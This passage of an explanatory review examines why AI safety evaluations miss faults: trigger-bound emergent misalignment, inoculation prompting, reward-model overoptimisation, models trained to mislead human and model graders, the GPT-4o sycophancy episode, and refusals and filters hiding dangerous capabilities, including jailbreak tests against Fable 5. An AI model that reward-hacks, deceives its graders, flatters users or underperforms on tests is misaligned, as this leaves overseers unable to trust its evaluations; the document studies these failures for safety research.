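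ContextLift only stops the misalignment from spreading. Treated models still gave bad advice more than 92 percent of the time when asked for advice in the field they had been trained on. Mai and Kaczér also caution that a low rate of misalignment under their cues does not show that a model is safe, since other triggers may exist.

The correlation may not be the whole explanation. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a larger Qwen model trained on medical data gave misaligned answers at most 0.5 percent of the time without the trigger and between 18.5 and 22.8 percent of the time with it. The gap was about as large when the training data contained no benign examples, so the model learned to confine its misbehaviour to the trigger without a contrast between good and bad examples.

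The standard questions are also too short to be a reliable test. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why researchers disagree about whether mixing in benign data works. In tests on two sizes of Qwen model, much of the disagreement came from the evaluation, because longer prompts substantially shifted the measured rate of misalignment. A remedy may therefore look better or worse than it is because of prompt length, even when no trigger is involved.

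### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers that a model is misaligned is more likely to try to repair it than to start again. Dubiński and colleagues simulated such a repair by training models only on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation.

The repair removed most of the harm. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, which the researchers put at ten times the rate without the prompt. That is roughly ten bad answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), compared with one without the prompt. The remaining misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt, so the repair had not quite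 returned the model to its original state.

Betley and colleagues had also written a version of the insecure-code data in which the user explicitly asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on it showed no broad misalignment, which suggested that the stated purpose had made the training harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and added similar language about preparing class materials to the standard questions. On average, 7.1 percent of the answers were then misaligned, while GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same added language. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent, so the original conclusion roughly held for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1.

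### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

*Inoculation prompting* uses the same idea deliberately. A developer who cannot remove bad examples from the training data adds an instruction to them that makes the bad behaviour appropriate, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model is meant to learn to misbehave only when told to, and the developer leaves the instruction out when people use it.

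Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with that instruction. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including a prompt to be maximally truth-seeking. The original GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers under the same prompts.

In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography (his favourite composer, for example), all in a distinctive format, among 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, models claimed to be Hitler 31 percent of the time when a prompt asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the behaviour largely disappeared when there was no system prompt. When the researchers restored the instruction, these nine models claimed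 to be Hitler almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. Models trained without inoculation had never claimed to be Hitler under the original instruction, so inoculation had created a new failure under that prompt.

With a different inoculation prompt, by contrast, the persona returned only under close paraphrases of the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues treat the two experiments as examples of what can happen, since a developer could not have used one to predict which triggers would work in the other.

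Part of inoculation's measured success may come from the difference between training and test prompts. Riché and nielsrolf (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven earlier experiments and added irrelevant instructions to the training prompts, such as a fact about Venus. In several cases, these also suppressed the unwanted behaviour in tests that left them out. Even training with a Qwen model's default system prompt and testing with a slightly different one lowered the measured misalignment. Apparently, any fixed text that appears in training but not in testing can have this effect. When the researchers reworded the inoculation prompt thousands of ways, so that the model could not link the behaviour to one phrase, the unwanted behaviour often returned.

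The seven experiments used small models and mostly one training run per condition. In one of them, irrelevant instructions made the trained behaviour spread more. Riché and nielsrolf could not say how much of inoculation's benefit comes from the changed prompt. But anyone who compares a model trained with an extra instruction to one trained without it changes both the intervention and the difficulty of the test.

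### Safe in conversation, unsafe at work

All of these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), from Anthropic, used a training process closer to what companies use. The models learned reward hacking (getting a high score from the grader without doing the task properly) and became more broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave them ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts.

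Dubiński and colleagues recount that this training brought misalignment on chat-like tests to zero, so a developer who ran only those tests would have found none. But on some agentic tests, in which a model works through a task by taking actions, up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained. The kind of work that companies now sell these models to do was enough to trigger it, without any secret phrase, because the safety training had not covered that work.

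Inoculation prompting worked much better for MacDiarmid and colleagues than the later experiments might suggest. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: the models in the earlier study learned from answers they had generated themselves, they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and reward hacking may be less strongly associated with malice than insecure code or a Nazi persona. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their models without the inoculation instruction, so the 75 to 90 percent reduction does not measure how the models would behave with it. When they rewrote old transcripts to include an instruction allowing hacks and fine-tuned on those, misalignment remained, especially in agentic tasks.

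### Effects outside the target

An intervention can also improve the behaviour it targets while making another worse. *Consistency training* rewards a model for giving consistent answers when a developer rewords a question, changes the format or samples the answer again. It doesn't require anyone to label the right answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of AISI tested seven such methods on 108 models with planted flaws, in 602 training runs.

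The methods reduced emergent misalignment in 72 percent of runs and reward hacking in 63 percent, but reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, in only 25 percent. One method trains the model so that its internal activity on a leading prompt matches its activity on a neutral one. It lowered reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points and raised sycophancy by 19. A developer who used this method to reduce reward hacking, and tested only for reward hacking, would have seen a large and real improvement but missed the increase in sycophancy.

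Africa and Mani think the difference lies in how stable each flaw is. Reward hacking took many forms in their models, whereas sycophantic answers mostly followed one template of praise and agreement, so consistency training could reinforce them. These models were already sycophantic before the training, and the same methods had helped in earlier studies that started from well-behaved models. Consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 points in two Llama models before instruction tuning, but hardly at all in their instruction-tuned versions. The risk for a finished chatbot may therefore be small, but companies also apply such methods earlier in training. Africa and Mani recommend red-teaming after consistency training as well as before it.

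*Alignment midtraining* aims to make a model apply principles in situations beyond those demonstrated in training. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, a developer trains the model on many documents describing how an AI should behave and why. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where the model chooses which trading ship to send on a voyage. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

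The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 choices in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, so the examples did not show which motive was correct. On new cases where the two conflicted, a large model that had read about the charter followed it 90 percent of the time, so the midtraining had worked. But when they replaced 164 of the examples (2 percent) with choices that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13 percent.

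In conversation, the two versions of this model knew the charter's clauses about equally well and endorsed the charter about equally often. A chat test would therefore have measured what the model had read, but given little evidence of what it would do as a dispatcher. Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples carried over weakly. The large model followed them 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the charter documents.

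Baines and colleagues deliberately used a simple training process and acknowledge that companies' methods may work better. Their experiment is still relevant to the advice training at Anthropic, where gains did appear on a very different test. Those gains are evidence about the model Anthropic tested, but a small amount of later training on conflicting examples could undo them without changing the model's statements about its values.

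### Reducing harm and showing its absence

The developers of these interventions can reasonably reply that a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances is much better than one that misbehaves everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues agree that the interventions may still be worthwhile. The interventions often removed misalignment from ordinary prompts and usually lowered it under triggers too, except with the Hitler persona.

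Misalignment fell further when GPT-4.1 wrote its own training data, which researchers call *on-policy* data. In one experiment, researchers trained the model to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt. When another model had written the answers, 21.6 percent of GPT-4.1's replies to the standard questions were misaligned under that prompt. When GPT-4.1 had written them itself, the figure was 11.6 percent, and the misalignment under harmless and opposite prompts disappeared. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

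Including the reasoning that led to each answer had a larger effect. The rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 under the inoculation prompt was 18.4 percent in the original experiment. It fell to 6.3 percent with answers from a model that had reasoned first, and to 3.1 percent when the training data also included the reasoning. In that reasoning, the model may note that the user wants a wrong answer, which would make the lie less likely to generalise. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that misalignment in GPT-4.1 also spread less to related prompts when the inoculated training data included examples of a model describing itself.

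Suppose that a model misbehaves in 20 percent of all conversations. After an intervention, it misbehaves only when a conversation contains a certain cue, and then 20 percent of the time. If one conversation in 100 contains the cue, the overall rate has fallen from 20 percent to 0.2 percent, a hundredfold reduction in harm. But if none of the developer's 800 test prompts contains the cue, the model will pass them all, as a model without the fault would, so passing is no evidence that the fault is gone.

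The same test result would also fit a far worse outcome. If the developer sold the model as a coding assistant and half of its conversations contained the cue, it would misbehave in 10 percent of them.

Drawing the test prompts at random from real use would help. If one conversation in 100 contained the cue, a random sample of 800 would include at least one failure about 80 percent of the time. If only one in 10,000 did, the sample would miss the problem more than 98 percent of the time. A rare cue can still do harm, because an attacker who learned of it could use it at will.

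The better option is to look for cues in the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues did when they added fishing trips and Python strings to the standard questions. They point out that someone who doesn't know what was in the bad training data is unlikely to guess the right cues, and that searching through every possible trigger may be impractical. The company that trained the model can inspect its own data, although it may not know which examples are bad. An outside assessor usually receives only the finished model.

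## Training on human approval: when the judge is also the target

Adding the right cue to a prompt exposes a hidden fault only if the grader can tell that the resulting answer is bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make bad answers harder to recognize, because developers often judge the trained model by the same kind of human approval they used to train it.

### How approval becomes a reward

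In the usual form of RLHF, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, many thousands of times. The model that learns to predict their choices, the reward model, gives any answer a score r. The standard assumption is that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

Equal scores mean that people are equally likely to pick either answer, and a gap of 3 means that they pick the higher-scoring one about 95 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

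*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it. Developers want correct answers, but they collect people's judgments and train the language model on the reward model's scores. If hurried people tend to trust a confident answer with a statistic in it, the reward model will probably score such answers highly, and the language model will learn to write them.

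Suppose the developer then runs what appears to be a held-out test, with people and prompts that had no part in the training. The new judges are also in a hurry and trust the same kind of answer as the original judges. Training has favoured wrong answers that people like them approve, so their approval is weaker evidence of correctness than it was for the old model.

### How the reward model's score and the truth separate

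Tracking this process with human judges throughout training would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

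They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score continued to rise. The gold score R followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they started. R is zero at the start, α controls the gain and β the loss, and both can depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data behind it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using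 data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

A developer who knew α and β could stop at the peak, but estimating them requires gold scores. The proxy's score doesn't show when the peak has passed.

Some of the gap between the proxy and gold scores comes from selecting on noise. If a proxy's score is the true score plus random error, picking the highest scores also favours errors that inflate the score. When the true score and the error are both normally distributed, the real share of the gain is the true score's variance divided by the total variance, or half if the two variances are equal. Under this model, more optimisation would always raise the true score a little. The gold score fell, so either something else also went wrong or the errors did not fit the model's assumptions.

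Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the results. Developers commonly add a penalty on KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point. This penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

Some newer methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods still overoptimize, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4's preferences used as the measure of true quality.

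Gao and colleagues could not describe the effect of more data as cleanly as the effect of a larger proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They proved this for a simplified setting and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Once K exceeds log M, moving the model further brings no more true improvement and may do damage. More data postpones that point very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41 percent.

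### People who accept more wrong answers

The gold scores in these experiments came from models. Wen and colleagues instead measured how RLHF affected real people's judgment on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. The model argued for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests.

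For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chatbot preferences and one on human judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how the students checked programs. The table gives the change in approval in percentage points and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted. The last column gives the likelihood ratio for approval, with correct and wrong answers in place of safe and unsafe models. These values are the highest possible, because they assume that evaluators approved every correct answer.

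| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

Correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which analyses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. Anyone measuring approval would have reported an improvement in all three cases.

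The rates for wrong answers cover only questions that both the old and the new model got wrong, so they do not reflect a change in difficulty. The evaluators did not know which model they were judging, and they spent at least as long on the trained one. After RLHF, the models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The training had made human approval a less valid way to evaluate the models. A detector that uses a model's internal activity did little better than chance on these models, although it had worked almost perfectly on a model with a planted flaw.

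The size of the effect is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The code also cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the language model could not have worked out the answer either. In the programming task, it truncated roughly a third of the problems.

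Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward still did not rise at the expense of accuracy. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead.

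The figures in the table therefore probably overstate what a competent developer would see on tasks like these. They still measure what happened when the graders lacked the information to check an answer. People who grade long reports or large programs may often lack that information too.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a marketplace test, empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and misleading half-truths all became more common as well.

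### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar failure reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. As well as flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

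OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The A/B test gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so user approval was a large part of the test as well as a part of the training reward. The test was therefore likely to give a good result whether the answers had become better or only more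 agreeable.

Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Accounts of the warning differ. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of New York Times reporting, says that users preferred a version known internally as HH and came back to it more often, but that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said it felt off. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarises the same reporting as saying that the team found HH too sycophantic. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In each account, the warning came from specialists who talked to the model rather than from the ratings and usage figures, which favoured release.

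OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. A sycophancy test need not depend on approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief revealed in the prompt, and someone who knows the facts can check for that agreement.

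For GPT-5, the company went further and used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. The drop in real traffic is good evidence that the improvement extends beyond the fixed set of conversations. But OpenAI does not say whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test scores. If it did, these results would all leave out any kind of flattery that the grader overlooks.

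### When a model supplies the reward and the score

Developers increasingly use language models as graders because they are faster and cheaper than people. Using the same grader for training and testing is common. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model on factual questions with one version of GPT-4o as the grader, then using the same version with the same instructions to score the model on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. Reusing a grader does little harm when it only has to compare an answer with a known correct one, but matters more when it has to decide whether medical advice is good.

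Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a grader's mistakes contribute to a rising score. Their graders checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met were ones that three stronger models all rejected.

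With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the panel rejected 39 percent of the new credits early in medical training and 65 percent by the end. In science, the share rose from 63 to 75 percent. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A developer who tested with GPT-4o-mini would have chosen a version from late in training.

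A grader from the same family as the training grader can miss some of the damage too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and used an unrelated model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to grade it before and after. The small model's score on rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A grader from the training grader's family found a smaller loss on the physician-written criteria. It passed answers that DeepSeek rejected on about a quarter of those criteria before the small model was trained, and on nearly half afterward. The trained model's answers were four times as long and often buried the important advice.

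The bias can also arise without reward, when a grader is related to the model that wrote the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned small "student" models on the answers. The three models then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the researchers measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the excess was 37.1 percent on one benchmark and 18.6 percent on another. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so a shared origin does not always distort the result.

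Switching to a different grader may not be enough. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small graders to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used them to train other models. When the small grader reasoned before scoring, the trained models also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b on prompts kept out of training, which would usually count as success. The researchers then read the answers and found that the models had learned to deceive the graders.

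The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. When GPT-4.1 judged a public creative-writing benchmark, one small model won about 90 percent of comparisons with a stronger model and ranked above several leading models. The deception may have transferred partly because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b.

### Judges who can check the answer

Much of this damage is avoidable when the grader can check the answer. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness instead of an imitation of human approval. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. The gain that Chandna and colleagues saw with full passages is consistent with these results. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a better training grader, which agreed with the panel on 92 percent of criteria. With this grader, the share of rejected credits stayed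 between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, and it did not grow during training.

Better checking helps only with what the rubric covers. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. Training had made answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and more long-winded, and the rubrics did little to penalise these faults. Unrelated judges can also disagree widely. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two such judges compare science answers without a rubric, one preferred the original model in about 1 percent of pairs and the other in about 90 percent. In creative and other writing, both strongly preferred the trained model.

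Researchers have mostly measured these effects using stronger models as the reference. The panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so it is a reasonable but fallible reference. Wen and colleagues used real people and known answers, but had only 45 evaluators, two tasks and small models. These experiments mainly measured correctness and the quality of advice. Harmfulness and honesty seldom have known answers, so developers who train on them must rely more on graders' judgment.

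Developers can watch for a gap between the training grader's scores and those of a second grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a routine in which, every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family score the same answers to prompts unlike those in training. A widening gap is a useful warning, because a fixed bias in either grader cannot make one score rise while the other falls. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, since Liu and colleagues found that a model can learn answers that deceive both the grader used in training and a second one used as a check.

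## Refusals, filters and removed knowledge: what they hide from capability tests

A deceived grader overestimates a model, but tests of dangerous capabilities are prone to underestimating it, because a refusal usually gets the same score as a failed attempt.

Capability tests measure how much a model could help someone cause harm, for example by planning the synthesis of a virus or breaking into a computer network. Companies use the results to decide how much protection a model needs, and a low score suggests it needs less. But graders look for correct solutions, so refusals and blocked answers also lower the score, which can make the model's existing protections seem unnecessary.

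### How a refusal becomes a failure

Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of the tasks in a test but refuses 70 percent of them, regardless of difficulty. Out of 100 tasks, it attempts 30 and solves 18, so it scores 18 percent. A model that attempts every task but can solve only 18 percent gets the same score, although the first is far more dangerous in the hands of anyone who can get past its refusals.

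Suppose the next version can solve 80 percent of the tasks but refuses 80 percent of them, so it scores 16 percent. Anyone following the scores would think the danger had fallen slightly, even though the model's ability had risen by a third.

Counting refusals separately gives the correct figure of 60 percent for the first model, which solved 18 of the 30 tasks it attempted. But this works only if the model refuses easy and hard tasks equally often. Otherwise, its true success rate could be anywhere from 18 percent, if it could have solved none of the 70 tasks it refused, to 88 percent, if it could have solved all of them. The tasks it refuses are also likely to be the most dangerous ones, which the testers most want to know about.

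A refusal may also fail to hold when the request is repeated. If the model refuses each request 70 percent of the time, independently, someone who asks five times has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one real attempt.

### Testing with and without safeguards

The research organisation FAR AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should test a model before and after adding safeguards and publish both results. The first test shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, for example because someone found a jailbreak, fine-tuned the model or stole its weights. The second shows whether the safeguards work.

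FAR AI compared what companies had published about their models up to early 2025. OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, but had not defined the term or reported results with safeguards. Google had reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1.

FAR AI had no access to the models without their safeguards, so it estimated what the models knew by asking weapons-related chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

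| Model | Correct answers to harmless questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

A test of compliance alone would show little difference between o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 knew far more chemistry, so jailbreaking it or stealing its weights would probably have mattered more. FAR AI presents this comparison as a demonstration of the approach rather than a formal assessment.

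### Helpful-only models that still refuse

A developer can measure ability more directly with a *helpful-only model*, a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests on several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different points in training, including some helpful-only ones. For the automated biology tests, the company reported the highest score from any snapshot. This was a cautious choice because the highest score is the most alarming one, although picking the best of several results generally makes a safety test less informative.

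To check whether its models had attempted the tasks, Anthropic also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests and look for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. One test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and get past DNA manufacturers' screening. The two newest helpful-only snapshots often refused this test's tasks, whereas earlier ones had refused less than 10 percent of the time on every task.

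Anthropic did not consider this a major problem because the earlier snapshots had done about as well on other biology tests, and its decision about which safeguards the model needed did not depend on this test. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the model not having improved at this particular task later in training, and the refusals made that hard to check.

Anthropic also looked for tests on which scores had fallen substantially during training. Apart from two AI research tests that encouraged reward hacking, every such fall came from an increase in refusals. So the pattern in the invented example, where a later version scores lower because it refuses more, occurs in practice. Anthropic had helpful-only results for those tests, so the falling scores did not mislead it.

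On some biology tests, refusals probably hide little knowledge. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal, scores on two sets of questions about laboratory work did not change significantly.

The problem of reluctant helpful-only models had not disappeared by June 2026, when the company published Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. This time a model graded 2,440 transcripts, 1,700 of them from biology tests on a helpful-only version, and a researcher read the nine that it had marked as suspicious. In six, the helpful-only model considered refusing but went ahead. In two others, both from a DNA screening test, its reasoning stated that it should not try too hard to evade the screening. (A model might also hold back deliberately because it recognises a test, which is a different problem.)

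Anthropic thinks these doubts had little effect on its conclusions, partly because the model generally completed the tasks anyway. Anthropic did not directly compare the performance of the helpful-only version and the final model, but expected their dangerous abilities to be similar.

Another way around refusals is to choose a harmless task that needs the same skills. Anthropic gave six biologists, each working with an expert in language models, 16 hours to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general biologist beat all three teams with a specialist in plant disease, which suggests that Mythos 5 had made up for the missing expertise. Of all the company's tests, this one gave the strongest sign that the model might help people develop *new* biological weapons. Because the task gave no grounds for refusal, the testers could use the final model instead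 of a helpful-only version. But they had to judge how far skill at protecting crops carries over to making weapons.

### One model in two configurations

Filters are easier to remove for a test than refusal training, because a developer can switch them off. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra classifiers, and the same is true of the later 5.1 versions. Anthropic offered Mythos only to vetted partners and released Fable to the public. Fable's extra classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the development of advanced AI, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities.

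When one of these classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the system passes it to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. When a developer connects to Fable directly, the system blocks flagged requests unless the developer has set up a fallback. A tester could therefore get three different results from the same weights and tasks.

In 250 attempts to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into a working attack, Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4 percent of the time with safeguards off, compared with 8.8 percent for Opus 4.8. A test of Fable in the app would probably score close to the lower figure, and a test through a connection that simply blocks requests might score near zero. Both results would accurately measure what those users could get, but not what the weights can do.

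| What the tester runs | What the result measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only version | What the model can do when it does not refuse | How the released product behaves |
| Mythos 5, filters off | What vetted partners can get, including any remaining refusals | How well Fable's filters work |
| Fable 5, ordinary requests | What the public gets from Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and the filters together | What happens if someone gets past the filters |
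| Fable 5, under attack | How hard the safeguards are to defeat | How capable the weights are without them |

Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off to measure the underlying model's ability. It did not report separate scores for Fable because it expected them to be nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. In one benchmark of attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, which supports that expectation. But the flags came after an average of 27 turns, so the stronger model may have done some useful work before the switch to Opus 4.8.

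Filters make little difference to the results of some tests. On a broad set of harmful requests in 16 policy areas, with no system prompt, 97.09 percent of Mythos 5's responses and 96.94 percent of Fable 5's were harmless, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the requests probably fell outside the subjects that the new classifiers cover, so this result is weak evidence about whether the classifiers work.

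To test the safeguards themselves, Anthropic had to rule out that a model had failed because it lacked the skill, so it chose cybersecurity tasks that the weaker Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. An automated attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73 percent of the tasks and Opus 4.8 57 percent, both with their usual safeguards, but Fable 5 only 5 percent. This is good evidence that Fable's safeguards make misuse harder, because an equally skilled model with weaker safeguards would very likely have completed more.

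Skilled testers at AISI made more progress. Within a few hours, they found a way to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. They were still working when Anthropic released the model. None of these results would apply to someone who had stolen the weights and could run them without filters. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing the model's unprotected biological abilities.

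Filters also change faster than weights. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of requests blocked by Fable 5's biology filters by about 85 percent, because the filters were stopping too many harmless ones. Fable's score on a biology test in June might therefore be a poor guide to its performance in September, even though the weights were the same.

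The filters sometimes affect tests unrelated to danger. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about the next version, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because the cybersecurity filters interrupted ordinary tasks. The post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 was on the fallback model. Those successes are evidence about the product as a whole, but not about the weights Fable shares with Mythos.

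The two November releases follow the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). System card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) show that the company ran its biology exercises with Mythos. Anthropic's reporting goes well beyond the practice that FAR AI criticised, since the June card states which configuration produced each result and gives figures for both configurations on harmful requests. However, readers still have to infer Fable's cybersecurity score from another model's.

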